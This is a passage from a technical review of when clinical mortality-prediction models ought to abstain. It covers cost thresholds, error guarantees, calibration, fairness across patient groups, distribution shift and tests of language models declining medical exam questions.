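Flagging a patient whose risk of death within a year is p has an expected penalty of (1 − p) × C_FP, where C_FP is the penalty for a false positive. This is at most d, the penalty for abstaining, when p ≥ 1 − d/C_FP. Calling the patient low risk has an expected penalty of p × C_FN, where C_FN is the penalty for a false negative, and this is at most d when p ≤ d/C_FN. Abstaining has the lowest expected penalty when p is between these two thresholds.

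This rule replaces the single decision threshold with a band in which the model abstains. When d reaches C_FP × C_FN/(C_FP + C_FN), the band disappears because both limits equal C_FP/(C_FP + C_FN), the threshold that the harms of false positives and false negatives alone would give. If d is larger, the model should always make a prediction.

When the two mistakes are equally bad, each with a loss of 1, the rule becomes the one Chow published in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of d = 0.2, where the model predicts only if the risk is below 20% or above 80%. That is a poor rule for prompting conversations because it would abstain on the woman with a 38% risk and on all of the 49% group, and few patients in any hospital have a risk above 80%.

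Suppose instead that a missed conversation is nine times as bad as a needless one, so C_FP is 1 and C_FN is 9. The band then depends on d as follows:

| Cost of abstaining (d) | Call low risk at or below | Flag at or above | Result for the 10,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.4% | 60% | Abstain on the 15% and 49% groups |
| 0.6 | 6.7% | 40% | Abstain on the 15% group, flag the 49% group |
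| 0.9 | 10% | 10% | Never abstain, flag both groups |

With d = 0.6, the middle policy has a total loss of 3,600: 1,890 from the 210 missed deaths, 510 from needless flags and 1,200 from 2,000 abstentions. Flagging everyone above 10% without abstaining would give a loss of 4,100. Abstaining therefore reduces the loss by about 12%, but the reduction disappears if d rises to 0.85.

The hard part is choosing d, the penalty for abstaining. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), a thesis on selective prediction, describes abstention as passing the case to a human expert, a stronger model or a further round of data collection. If the case goes to a nurse, for example, d should include both the time it takes to read the chart and the harm from any mistakes the nurse makes. If the hospital counts only the reading time, d will be too low and the model will abstain too often.

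The rule fails badly if nobody reviews the patient, because abstaining then has the same effect as calling the patient low risk. The expected cost of abstaining becomes p × C_FN. For a patient in the 49% group, that is 4.41, more than eight times the expected cost of a flag (0.51).

A hospital that can't weigh abstentions against errors can set a target instead. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two versions. The user can set the highest acceptable error rate and look for the selection rule with the most coverage, or set the lowest acceptable coverage and look for the rule with the fewest errors. In the example, an error limit of 5% would allow predictions for all of the 3% group and 1,400 of the 15% group, a coverage of 84%. A minimum coverage of 80% would give an accuracy of 95.5%. In both cases, the model would abstain for everyone in the 49%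 group.

Setting a target instead of a cost doesn't solve that problem. Kompa, Snoek and Beam (2021), in *Second opinion needed*, note that researchers can convert an abstention rule based on one into a rule based on the other. The choice of which errors to count, and how heavily, matters more. *MOBA* (2019) reviews methods that weight the two kinds of error differently. One method requires every cost, including the cost of abstaining, while another requires only the costs of the two errors and a limit on how often the model abstains.

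*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) sets a separate cap on the abstention rate for each outcome, which may be the most useful constraint for predicting mortality. A hospital could require that the model abstain on no more than 30% of the patients who die. In the example, this would allow abstention on the 15% group, which has exactly 30% of the deaths, but rule out the policy with 97% accuracy, which abstains on 79% of them. The method doesn't require error costs, but it does require past patients with known outcomes, because nobody can tell in advance which cap applies to a patient.

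### Guaranteeing an error rate

An error rate measured on past patients may be partly due to luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv show how to choose a confidence cut-off whose error rate on new patients will very probably stay under a chosen limit. Their method works with any trained model and any confidence score, and needs only a sample of patients with known outcomes who were not in the training data.

The method begins by ranking these held-out patients by confidence. It tries a cut-off, accepts the n patients above it, and counts the k wrong predictions among them. It then calculates an upper bound b on the true error rate, which is the value that solves

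Σ (from j = 0 to k) of C(n, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(n−j) = δ.

C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j patients from n. The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors if the true error rate were b. With δ = 5%, an error rate above b would produce so few errors less than 5% of the time. If b is below the hospital's limit, the method tries a looser cut-off, and if b is above the limit, it tries a stricter one. Each step halves the range left to search. Each extra try adds a chance that b falls below the true error rate by luck, so the method divides δ by the number of tries.

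Suppose a hospital sets aside the records of 1,430 patients, and a cut-off accepts 1,000 of them with 30 errors, an observed error rate of 3%. For a single try, the upper bound on the true error rate is about 4%. The search through 1,430 patients takes 11 steps, so each try gets a δ of about 0.45%, and the bound rises to 4.7%. A hospital with a limit of 5% could use this cut-off, but one with a limit of 4% would need the model to abstain more often or would have to collect more records. A small sample raises the bound much more than the search does. With 3 errors among 100 accepted patients, the bound is 7.6% even for a single try.

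Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on a network that sorted small photographs into ten categories and was wrong on about 6.5% of them. With an error limit of 1% and a δ of 0.1%, the resulting system answered for 79% of new images and was wrong on 0.92% of those. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) applies a similar procedure to language models that answer questions.

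The guarantee assumes that the held-out patients and future patients are random draws from the same population. A one-year mortality model can hardly meet that condition exactly, because the hospital admitted even the newest held-out patients at least a year before the patients it now scores.

A patient population can change quickly, as it did during Covid-19. In *Prognosis Prediction in Covid-19 Patients from Lab Tests and X-ray Data*, Gerevini, Maroldi and colleagues (2020) built models of death in hospital for patients in Brescia, Italy. The death rate among patients admitted in late February and early March 2020 was about twice the rate among those admitted from late March to the end of April, so they trained separate models for the two periods. A guarantee calculated in the first weeks would have been based on patients quite unlike those admitted a month later.

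Their models could also abstain. Training capped abstention at 25%, with no formal guarantee that the cap would hold on new patients. Abstention stayed below the cap in 11 of the 12 test sets and reached 26.1% in the other. In that test set, which used data from the sixth day in hospital, the AUC was 0.756 for all patients and 0.836 for those who received a prediction. Abstention raised the AUC in 11 of the 12 sets and lowered it slightly in one. The test sets were small, so some of these differences may be chance.

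*Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) describes one way to keep checking a model as conditions change. The operator recalculates a bound on selective risk over a recent window of cases, using the true outcomes of a random sample from that window. For a one-year model, the most recent window with complete outcomes would have ended a year ago. A hospital could watch deaths within 90 days as an earlier warning, but a stable error rate at 90 days would not prove that the one-year rate was stable.

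A model could also meet the guarantee without finding anyone who will die. For example, it could easily pass a 5% limit by predicting survival for the 3% group and abstaining on everyone else. The bound covers the average over all accepted patients, so the error rate could be much higher in some groups. But a hospital can apply the same method to flagged patients alone and count each survivor as an error. The method then looks for a risk cut-off above which the PPV is very probably at least, say, 40%, which is closer to what a palliative care team needs to know.

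### Uncertain outcomes and uncertain risks

Confidence scores like the larger of p and 1 − p treat a 38% risk as a weak prediction, regardless of how much data supports it. If the model learned from thousands of patients like the woman with heart failure, and 38% of them died, the estimate is about as good as it can be. It gives her physician important information even though her outcome is uncertain. If the model learned from only a handful of similar patients, her true risk might be 10% or 70%, and the estimate is of little use to her physician.

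Statisticians call uncertainty that comes from chance in the outcome *aleatoric* and uncertainty that comes from a lack of knowledge *epistemic*. More training data can reduce only epistemic uncertainty. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, argue that a model should abstain when its risk estimate is unreliable, even if that means giving predictions for patients whose outcome is very uncertain. In their example, a patient has a 30% chance of developing lung cancer. A prediction of "no cancer" will probably be right, but knowing that the risk is 30% could change the patient's care completely. A model that abstains to improve its accuracy would withhold that estimate and give predictions for patients whose outcome was already clear.

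Fisch and colleagues instead aim for *selective calibration*, meaning that the risks a model does give should be well calibrated, and that it should abstain where they are unlikely to be. They train a second network to recognise unreliable predictions, using held-out data that they distort in many ways. In tests on images and lung cancer scans, this cut calibration error, averaged over different levels of coverage, by 18% to 25% compared with standard confidence scores.

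The San Francisco mortality model underestimated the risk of patients under 60 with predicted risks above 40%. With this approach, the hospital could withhold these patients' predictions until someone had corrected the model. Abstaining by confidence would not single them out, because it would treat a 45% risk the same way whether the patient was 50 or 85.

A one-year mortality model should usually abstain when its risk estimate is uncertain, and usually should not when only the outcome is uncertain. The exception is when someone else can find out more. If a scan or a doctor's knowledge of the patient would change a 38% risk to 5% or 80%, there is good reason to hand the case over even though the model's estimate is sound. For a forecast a year ahead, often nobody can do that. In the comparison by Bao and colleagues, most of the clinicians were also wrong in most of the cases the AI agent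 got wrong, so handing those cases to a clinician would usually not have removed the error.

### How to measure doubt about a risk

Developers can measure how uncertain a risk estimate is by retraining the model many times on random resamples of its training data, a method called bootstrapping. If the woman's risk stays between 34% and 42% in 90% of the retrained models, the estimate is stable. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, recommend that developers report such intervals. Their example is a 54-year-old with a brain injury, whose risk of death or severe disability within six months is 59%, with an interval of 48% to 69%. Every value in that interval means a high risk. If the interval ran from 8% to 89%, a doctor could reasonably decide not to use the model for this patient.

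Li and Engelhard (2026), in *Extending ROC Analysis to Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction with an Interval-Based AUC (iAUC)*, use an interval for each patient's predicted risk to decide when to abstain. The system flags the patient if the whole interval is above the decision threshold, calls the patient low risk if the whole interval is below it, and abstains if the interval contains the threshold.

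The rule doesn't account for how much a wrong choice would matter. If a missed conversation is nine times as bad as a needless one, the threshold is 10%, and intervals of 8% to 13% and 2% to 60% both contain it. With the first interval, a wrong choice adds on average at most 0.3 times the harm of a needless conversation. With the second, failing to flag a patient whose true risk is 60% adds on average five times the harm of a needless conversation. It would be sensible to abstain only in the second case.

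Clinicians also have to decide what to do while they wait for better information. Riley and colleagues recommend using the average of all the plausible risks, which can differ from the model's usual estimate. In their example, a man wants a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer is 5% or more. The model's usual estimate is 5.1%, but the average across the bootstrap versions of the model is 4.7%, so the better decision is no biopsy.

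Bootstrap intervals cover only part of the uncertainty about a risk. In *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025), Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues trained 59,400 models to estimate the chance that an ovarian tumour was cancer, and applied all of them to the same 100 patients. When the models differed only in their random sample of 400 training patients, the estimates for one patient spanned 22 percentage points on average (leaving out the most extreme 5%). With 10,000 training patients, the span fell to 4 points.

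They also varied the type of model, how the inputs were defined and measured, and which hospital supplied the training data. Even with 10,000 training patients, the average span was now 39 points, and for one patient it was 99. The models still had an average AUC of 0.92 to 0.93, so the usual tests would not have revealed the problem. With a 10% threshold for specialist surgery, an average of 11% of the models disagreed with the majority about whether a patient should have it.

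A bootstrap would have shown only the 4 points. Barreñada and colleagues still suggest the bootstrap as a starting point, for example by abstaining unless a prediction rests on the equivalent of at least ten similar patients. The numbers are probably smaller for one-year mortality, because it is rarer than cancer was among these tumours (37%) and risks vary less when an outcome is rarer. But two hospitals with equally good mortality models could still give the same patient very different risks without either model abstaining.

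Developers can also have the system abstain when a patient resembles no one in the training data, which Hendrickx and colleagues call *novelty rejection*. This check can run before the predictor, as a filter on the record. In *ambiguity rejection*, by contrast, the system abstains because patients with similar records have different outcomes or because the model is too simple to separate them. A novelty filter would suit a hospital that built its model on adult inpatients and then received a patient with an illness nobody there had treated before.

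### A test on clinical notes

Two studies have tested abstention on records from intensive care. Both predict death in hospital, not within a year.

*Uncertainty-aware abstention in medical diagnosis based on medical texts* (Vazhentsev, Sviridov and colleagues, 2025) compares 17 ways of scoring uncertainty. For mortality, it uses a language model trained on doctors' and nurses' notes from MIMIC-III, the predecessor of the Boston database MIMIC-IV. With data prepared as in *MeDAL* (Wen, Lu and Reddy, 2020), the model predicts whether a patient will die by the end of the admission, using only notes written at least 24 hours before it ends. The model was right for about 84% of notes.

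For each score, Vazhentsev and colleagues drew the risk–coverage curve and measured the area under it. They rescaled the area so that 0 means abstaining at random and 1 means abstaining on every wrong prediction first. These are some of the results:

| Uncertainty score | Abstaining on up to half of notes | Whole curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the likelier outcome | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.49 | 0.66–0.67 |
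| HUQ-2 (best versions) | 0.47 | 0.69 |

Monte Carlo dropout runs the model 20 times on the same note, switching off a different random part of the network each time, and measures how much the predictions vary. HUQ-2, the researchers' own method, combines the model's ordinary confidence with a measure of how far the note is from the training data. It needs only one run, so it takes much less computation.

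These areas are hard to interpret, but they can be converted roughly into error rates. Without abstention, about 16% of predictions were wrong. Averaged over abstention levels from none to half, the error rate was about 11% with simple confidence and 9.5% with Monte Carlo dropout. A perfect confidence score would have reached just under 3%. Abstaining with simple confidence therefore lowered the error rate more than switching from simple confidence to Monte Carlo dropout did.

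Two other simple scores, entropy and the gap between the two outcome probabilities, came out at −0.27, much worse than random. This is almost certainly a mistake in the study, because with only two possible outcomes both scores must rank predictions in the same order as simple confidence, as they did in the study's tests on detecting depression and anxiety. The researchers probably applied the two scores the wrong way round.

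A hospital can learn little from this test about the accuracy to expect on its wards. To balance the data, Wen and colleagues used at most four notes from each survivor, so about half of the notes came from patients who died, although only about one patient in ten did. At the real death rate, the model's PPV would be much lower, and predicting survival for everyone would be more accurate than the model's 84%.

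The best score also depended on the task. Monte Carlo dropout did well on mortality, but for assigning diagnosis codes it did worse than abstaining at random. A hospital would need to test a score on its own model and outcome before relying on it. Vazhentsev and colleagues warn that none of the methods can guarantee a high uncertainty score for a wrong prediction.

### A test with risk intervals

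Li and Engelhard tested their interval rule on 54,473 intensive care stays from MIMIC-IV. They trained four types of model on 47 inputs from the first 24 hours, such as age and laboratory results. They retrained each type on 300 bootstrap samples and took the middle 90% of each patient's predicted risks as that patient's interval. Their main threshold was the share of patients who died in hospital, about 10.6%.

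How often a model abstained depended heavily on its type. Logistic regression abstained on 13.7% of patients, a random forest on 24.8%, gradient boosting on 31.7% and a small neural network on 47.6%. Logistic regression abstained least but also had the lowest AUC (0.77, compared with 0.81 to 0.84 for the others). A simple model changes little when developers retrain it on a slightly different sample, so its intervals are narrow even where it is wrong.

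Li and Engelhard compared every patient who died with every patient who survived. For logistic regression, the two patients' intervals overlapped in 17% of pairs, and in another 15% the survivor's whole interval was above that of the patient who died. For the neural network, the intervals overlapped in 58% of pairs, but the survivor's whole interval was higher in only 1.5%.

Among patients with a prediction, the neural network's sensitivity rose from 75.7% to 82.4%, and the share of survivors it flagged fell from 27.4% to 9.3%. But it abstained on 60.6% of the patients who died and 46.1% of those who survived. The table converts these rates into approximate numbers of patients in the test set and adds the same network with a 20% threshold and no abstention.

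| | Threshold 10.6%, no abstention | Threshold 10.6%, abstaining on 47.6% | Threshold 20%, no abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths flagged (of 1,730) | 1,310 | 560 | 840 |
| Survivors flagged (of 14,610) | 4,000 | 730 | 1,490 |
| Deaths with no prediction | 0 | 1,050 | 0 |
| PPV | 25% | 43% | 36% |
| Accuracy among patients with a prediction | 73% | 90% | 85% |

Abstention raised accuracy by 17 percentage points and PPV by 18, but it also cut the number of deaths flagged by more than half. The resulting 90% accuracy is unimpressive, because only 8% of the patients with a prediction died, so predicting survival for all of them would have been 92% accurate.

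Abstaining under this rule works partly like raising the threshold, since the system flags a patient only if the whole interval is above 10.6%. Raising the threshold to 20% flags 280 more of the patients who died than abstention does, but also causes 760 more false alarms. The study doesn't compare the two approaches at the same number of flags, so we can't tell whether using the intervals identifies patients that a higher threshold would miss.

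With the 20% threshold, abstention lowered all four models' sensitivity even among the patients who still received a prediction. The neural network's sensitivity fell from 48.5% to 43.8%.

The best column of the table depends on the use. Suppose nobody reviews the patients on whom the network abstains. For an action with a threshold of 10%, the plain flags have a net benefit equal to about 865 correct flags with no false alarms, compared with 480 for the abstaining version. At a threshold of 40%, only the abstaining version does more good than harm, because only its PPV is above 40%.

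If someone reviews the patients without a prediction, the abstaining version could do better for the conversation as well. But the reviewers would have about 7,780 patients, nearly half of the test set. About 13.5% of those patients died, which is higher than the death rate among patients with a prediction and higher than the threshold at which the network would normally flag someone.

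## Which patients does an abstaining model leave out, and when does abstention fail?

Abstention removes errors only if a model is less confident in its wrong predictions than in its right ones. If it is confidently wrong about some type of patient, it keeps those predictions and withholds more accurate ones about other patients. Overall accuracy can still rise, so the usual measures may not reveal the problem.

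### Rare outcomes

The most detailed evidence on rare outcomes comes from intensive care and concerns diagnoses, not death. In *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026) trained five models to predict which of 25 conditions a patient had, using the Boston database MIMIC-IV and matching chest X-rays. One model used only measurements from the record, one used only the X-ray, and three (MedFuse, DrFuse and MeTra) combined the two in different ways. Each model abstained first on the predictions closest to 50%. The researchers averaged each model's AUC over many levels of abstention.

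This average was lower than the ordinary AUC for all five models. It would have been higher if abstention had worked. MedFuse had the highest scores, with an AUC of 0.739 without abstention and 0.705 with it, averaged over the 25 conditions. The table shows how much the effect on MedFuse varied between conditions.

| Condition | Share of patients who had it | AUC without abstention | AUC averaged over abstention levels |
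|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke and similar conditions | 8% | 0.856 | 0.560 |
| Heart attack | 9% | 0.713 | 0.633 |
| Heart conduction disorders | 11% | 0.824 | 0.826 |
| Diabetes with complications | 12% | 0.855 | 0.676 |
| Heart failure | 31% | 0.792 | 0.842 |
| Fluid and electrolyte disorders | 45% | 0.718 | 0.755 |

Abstention helped with the common conditions in the table and hurt with most of the rare ones. For stroke, the AUC fell almost to chance. The standard calibration check did not reveal this, because MedFuse's stroke risks were off by less than one percentage point on average. That average mostly reflected the roughly 92% of patients who had no stroke. Among the patients who did have one, the error was 51 points.

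Poor calibration is probably not the main reason abstention fails for rare conditions, although Lechuga López and colleagues conclude that it is. Across conditions, abstention did give worse results when the model's error was larger among patients who had the condition. But that error is in effect 100% minus the average risk the model gave those patients. For heart attacks, the published figures imply an average predicted risk of about 13% for patients who had one and 8% for those who didn't. The average over all patients is close to the true rate of 8.6%, as it should be in a well-calibrated model.

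The 10,000 patients in the last section's example show the same pattern, although their predicted risks of 3%, 15% and 49% are exactly right. Measured in the same way, the error averages 71 points for the 1,000 who die and 8 points for the survivors. The AUC is 0.81 for everyone, 0.69 after the model abstains on the 49% group, and 0.5 after it abstains on the 15% group too. When an outcome is rare, the patients whose predicted risk is closest to 50% are usually the ones at highest risk. Abstaining on them leaves only patients with low predicted risks, and the model can hardly tell the few who die from the rest.

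If this is right, recalibrating the model won't help. Lechuga López and colleagues tried temperature scaling, a standard method that moves all of a model's risks towards or away from 50%. The average AUC with abstention stayed at 0.705 because temperature scaling doesn't change the order in which the model abstains. Giving the rare conditions more weight in training raised the average to 0.764, but the gains for single conditions were rarely statistically significant and overall calibration got worse. The extra weight pushes up the predicted risks for rare conditions, so the model no longer abstains mainly on the patients most likely to have them. A hospital can set the abstention band according to how harmful each kind of error is, which has much the same effect without distorting the risks.

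A better measure of uncertainty may also help. *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (2026) compares MedFuse with MedCertAIn, a version that estimates uncertainty differently. Among men, abstention lowered MedFuse's AUC from 0.792 to 0.603 but raised MedCertAIn's from 0.810 to 0.832. The results for women were almost the same.

A statistical guarantee can also be nearly useless when deaths are rare. Conformal prediction, a popular method with such a guarantee, gives each patient a set of possible outcomes containing "survives", "dies" or both. A set with both is in effect an abstention. The method makes the sets just large enough to contain the true outcome for a chosen share of patients, such as 90%. (Papers on the method call this share "coverage", which is not the share of patients who get a prediction.) *Missingness-Aware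 Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (2026) tested the method on intensive care patients, of whom 8% to 11% died. In seven of the ten test groups, fewer than 10% died, so the method could have met a 90% target while being wrong about every death.

If the sets are right for a share C of all patients and a share μ of patients die, the sets must be right for at least 1 − (1 − C)/μ of the patients who die. If that number is negative, the sets could be wrong for all of them. At Sherbrooke, where 17% died within the year, a 90% guarantee would ensure correct sets for only 41% of the patients who died. Among the older adults in the Southeast, where 2.7% died, the sets could be wrong for every patient who died even with a 97% guarantee.

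### Patients in smaller groups

Abstention can also raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy for one group of patients. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) gave the first clear demonstration, on five datasets of photographs, texts and X-rays. In each, the models could learn a shortcut that worked for most cases and failed for some. The medical dataset had 156,848 chest X-rays, and the task was to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this fluid with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube. It then misses patients with untreated fluid, who most need the diagnosis.

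Average accuracy rose in all five collections as the models abstained more. Accuracy for the worst-served group fell steadily in one collection, and in three others, including the X-rays, it rose at some levels of abstention and fell at others. In the fifth it rose, but more slowly than for everyone else. When the model abstained on half of all cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst.

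Jones and colleagues explain this with the *margin*, which is the model's confidence in a prediction, made negative if the prediction is wrong. Abstention removes the predictions with margins near zero. Suppose there are two groups of patients, and the margins in each form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The curve is centred on 1.5 for the first group, which contains nine tenths of patients, and on −0.5 for the second. Suppose also that the model abstains when its confidence is below 1.

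| | Most patients (90%) | Small group (10%) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without abstention | 93% | 31% | 87% |
| Accuracy among patients with a prediction | 99% | 18% | 95% |
| Coverage | 70% | 38% | 67% |

A hospital that looked only at the last column would see accuracy rise by eight points. In the small group, abstention removes most of the few correct predictions and leaves the confident mistakes. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a broad family of symmetric curves, abstention raises accuracy if it started above 50% and lowers it if it started below.

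Models are often wrong about most of the patients who die. The best Sherbrooke model flagged only 37% of them at the threshold used. Li and Engelhard's intensive care test fits the rule that abstention helps groups the model mostly gets right and hurts groups it mostly gets wrong. Abstention raised their neural network's sensitivity at the 10.6% threshold, where it started well above 50%, and lowered it at the 20% threshold, where it started just below 50%.

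Groups with better starting accuracy can lose out too. Jones and colleagues compared each model with a hypothetical one that made the same numbers of right and wrong predictions but spread its abstentions over the groups at random. The real models did substantially worse for the worst-served group. As a remedy, they tested training the model to minimise the error of the worst-performing group instead of the average error. This made accuracy similar across groups before any abstention, and abstaining then improved accuracy for every group. But the method requires knowing which group each training patient belongs to. A hospital could use age or diagnosis, but its records of race and ethnicity are often unreliable.

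Jones and colleagues looked mainly at accuracy and left fair coverage to later work. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) argues that models are often most uncertain about groups with few examples in the training data, so abstention withholds the most predictions from these groups and can widen existing gaps. Clinicians treating patients in these groups then have to decide without the model's help.

Researchers have since tried to build fairness into the abstention rule, for example by requiring similar abstention across groups. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues, 2025) describes IFAC, a system that can abstain when a prediction looks unfair as well as when it is uncertain. IFAC first searches past predictions for suspicious patterns. In one example, a model predicts a low income for 90% of Black people with a master's degree but 40% of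 other people with the same degree. If a person fits such a pattern, IFAC compares them with the most similar people from a favoured group, such as white men, and from the other groups. If the outcomes differ enough, it treats the prediction as unfair.

IFAC keeps predictions that look fair and certain, abstains on those that are either unfair or uncertain but not both, and reverses those that are both, on the grounds that they were probably wrong. This reduced the differences between groups in error rates and in favourable decisions among the people who still got a prediction. The reviewer receives the reason for each fairness-based abstention and can judge whether the concern is justified.

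Lenders and colleagues tested IFAC on data such as income, and it would need changes before a hospital could use it to predict death. Different predictions for two similar people are often a sign of discrimination in lending, but in predicting death they may be accurate, because one group may die sooner, perhaps because of worse care. Abstaining in those cases would withhold a correct warning from the patients who need it most, and reversing the prediction would be worse. A hospital could still use IFAC's search for patterns if it compared predictions with actual deaths instead of with predictions for other groups.

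*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) criticises most existing methods for checking only broad groups, which can hide gaps within them. When a subgroup is small, its own method also uses data from the wider group that the subgroup belongs to, and it abstains only if the evidence rules out every consistent prediction. A 50-year-old with a rare cancer would therefore get a mortality risk based partly on other cancer patients of about that age, which is misleading if the rare cancer behaves differently from the others.

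### Unfamiliar patients

A model can also make confident predictions for patients unlike any in its training data. Feng, Sondhi and colleagues (2019), in *Selective prediction-set models with coverage guarantees*, trained models of death in hospital on intensive care patients aged 40 or under, then applied them to older patients. They left age out of the inputs to test whether a model could detect patients unlike those it was trained on from their other measurements.

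They compared three rules for abstaining. The simplest abstained when the predicted risk was between about 20% and 80%. The next also abstained on patients whom a separate program marked as outliers. The third was their own method, which penalises the model during training for making predictions across the whole range of possible records, so that it tends to predict only where enough training patients support it.

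The table gives each rule's coverage and loss (lower is better). The loss is the log loss used in training, with each abstention counted as a fixed 0.5.

| Rule | Coverage, 40 or under | Loss, 40 or under | Coverage, over 40 | Loss, over 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk between 20% and 80% | 97.2% | 0.220 | 97.2% | 0.903 |
| Same, plus outlier check | 91.7% | 0.200 | 74.1% | 0.809 |
| Feng's method | 96.7% | 0.113 | 96.6% | 0.467 |

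The simplest rule abstained no more often on the older patients, although its loss was four times as high for them. Abstaining on all of them would have been much better, with a loss of 0.5. Even predicting a 50% risk for every older patient would have been better, with a loss of 0.69. The outlier check withheld about a quarter of the predictions but still had a loss of 0.809. Feng's method was the best of the three, but only slightly better than abstaining on everyone over 40.

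This test is harsh because Feng and colleagues kept newborns in the data, so the training patients differed from the older ones far more than one hospital's patients usually differ from another's. They also trained on only about 3,900 patients. Still, a larger difference should be easier to detect, and the plain confidence rule didn't detect it.

### What a guarantee is worth after a change

Feng and colleagues also estimate, with a margin of error, how often their accepted prediction sets will contain the true outcome. Like conformal sets, these sets can contain one outcome or both. When they trained and tested on all ages, they estimated 95.3%, and the actual figure was 95.0%. As with Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound, the estimate holds only while the patient population stays the same.

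An error guarantee can fail even if every predicted risk stays correct. In the example of 10,000 patients, suppose the hospital abstains on the 49% group and predicts survival for the 7,000 patients at 3% risk and the 2,000 at 15%. The error rate for these 9,000 patients is 5.7%. If the hospital starts to admit older patients, so that 5,000 are at 3% and 4,000 are at 15%, the error rate rises to 8.3%.

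A change in coding practice can do more damage, because it makes the predicted risks wrong. American hospitals switched to a new set of diagnosis codes in October 2015. A model that counts the old codes would find none in newer records, and a record with no diagnoses looks like a healthy person's. The model could then give very ill patients a low risk with high confidence, and a rule based on confidence would not withhold those predictions.

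*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports a similarly large failure in models of chronic kidney disease. The models' conformal sets were meant to contain the right answer for 90% of patients. They did so for up to 97% of patients in the original data, but only 22% to 25% in the Boston database. Two of the models almost always gave a single answer there, so about three quarters of their patients got a confident wrong answer. A hospital can monitor the abstention rate from the first day, but here the rate would have been very low and would not have revealed these errors.

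It is also hard to tell from the records alone whether a change matters. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) tested models on data from before and after the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. On the earlier data, the share of prediction sets that contained the true outcome was close to the 90% target. On the later data, it ranged from 12% to 100% across tasks. Statistical tests detected a change in the data for every task, so they could not separate the harmless changes from the harmful ones.

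The usual remedy is to recalculate the abstention cut-off on recent local patients, as *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) recommends. If only the proportion of patients who die within a year has changed, and the hospital knows the new proportion, it can reweight the data from earlier patients instead. After a merger, a new coding system or an epidemic, a hospital should not rely on its guarantee until it knows the one-year outcomes of patients admitted since.

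### Language models that can decline to answer

A language model can abstain more directly by choosing an option such as "I don't know". In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works on multiple-choice medical exam questions. They had another language model remove the most important fact from each question, and added an option to abstain.

Human annotators reviewed 50 of the questions and labelled 49. They judged that a clinician would decline to answer 38 of these without the missing fact. The models tested, from the general-purpose Qwen family, abstained on seven questions, including five of the 38, so they made only 13% of the abstentions that the annotators thought warranted. With so few questions, the true figure could be from about 6% to 27%.

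In the larger test, abstention depended heavily on the instructions. One Qwen model abstained on 60% of complete questions when told to reason step by step, but on 17% when also given four worked examples. Without the examples, removing the key fact raised its abstention rate only from 60% to 71%. MedGemma, a small model built for medicine, abstained on about 1% of the questions with a missing fact. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 never abstained on one of the two question sets, under any instructions, which may partly reflect how the researchers extracted the answers.

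These models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, and answering exam questions is a different task from estimating a patient's risk of dying. Still, the test is a reason not to rely on simply asking a language model to say when it is unsure. Machcha and colleagues found that the probabilities the models gave to each answer were a more reliable signal. Most models were less accurate when these probabilities left more answers plausible. A hospital that uses a language model to predict death from notes should base its abstention rule on such probabilities and check the rule against patients whose outcomes it knows.

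### What a report of an abstaining model should state

A study of an abstaining mortality model should report its coverage for all patients, and separately for those who died and those who survived. It should also report sensitivity over all patients who died, including those without a prediction. The figures are linked:

sensitivity over all patients = coverage among patients who die × sensitivity among those of them who got a prediction.

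For Li and Engelhard's neural network at the lower threshold, this is 39% × 82%, or about 32%.

The study should report the same figures for each important group of patients, such as age bands, sexes, ethnic groups and main diagnoses. Suppose a model's sensitivity among patients who receive a prediction is 70%, both for people over 75 and for people under 60. If it makes a prediction for 90% of the older patients who die and 40% of the younger ones, it finds 63% of the deaths in the older group and 28% in the younger. This difference would not show in the overall coverage or in the two equal sensitivities.

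Many patient groups will be too small for a precise estimate of a model's sensitivity. *Beyond Demographic Balance* (2026) tested mortality models on MIMIC-IV and divided patients by ethnicity, gender and insurance into 30 groups, half of which had five deaths or fewer. If a model flags four of five patients who die, its measured sensitivity is 80%, but the true value could be anywhere from 38% to 96%. The study found a similar sensitivity for all Black patients together, and with 41 deaths the range narrows to about 66% to 90%. Abstention makes this problem worse because it removes some deaths from the count. A study should therefore give the number of deaths in each group next to each percentage, and pool several years of patients where it can.

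A report on an abstaining model should state which patients the developers used to set the abstention cut-off, and when the hospital admitted them, so readers can judge whether any guarantee still applies. It should also compare the model with the same model without abstention, at a threshold that flags the same number of patients. If the model without abstention finds as many of the patients who die, abstention has not improved the alerts.

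## What do clinicians do when the model gives no prediction?

Most estimates of how much abstention helps come from simulations. Researchers take past cases with both a model's prediction and a clinician's own decision, then use the prediction where the model gives one and the clinician's decision where it abstains. Suppose a model is right about 679 of the 700 patients it accepts, and doctors working alone were right about 240 of the other 300. The simulated team is right about 919 of the 1,000 patients.

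The simulation assumes that a doctor who learns that the model abstained will decide as if there were no model. If knowing about the abstention changes the doctor's decision, the simulated figure is wrong, and the past data would not show the error.

### A test with respiratory failure

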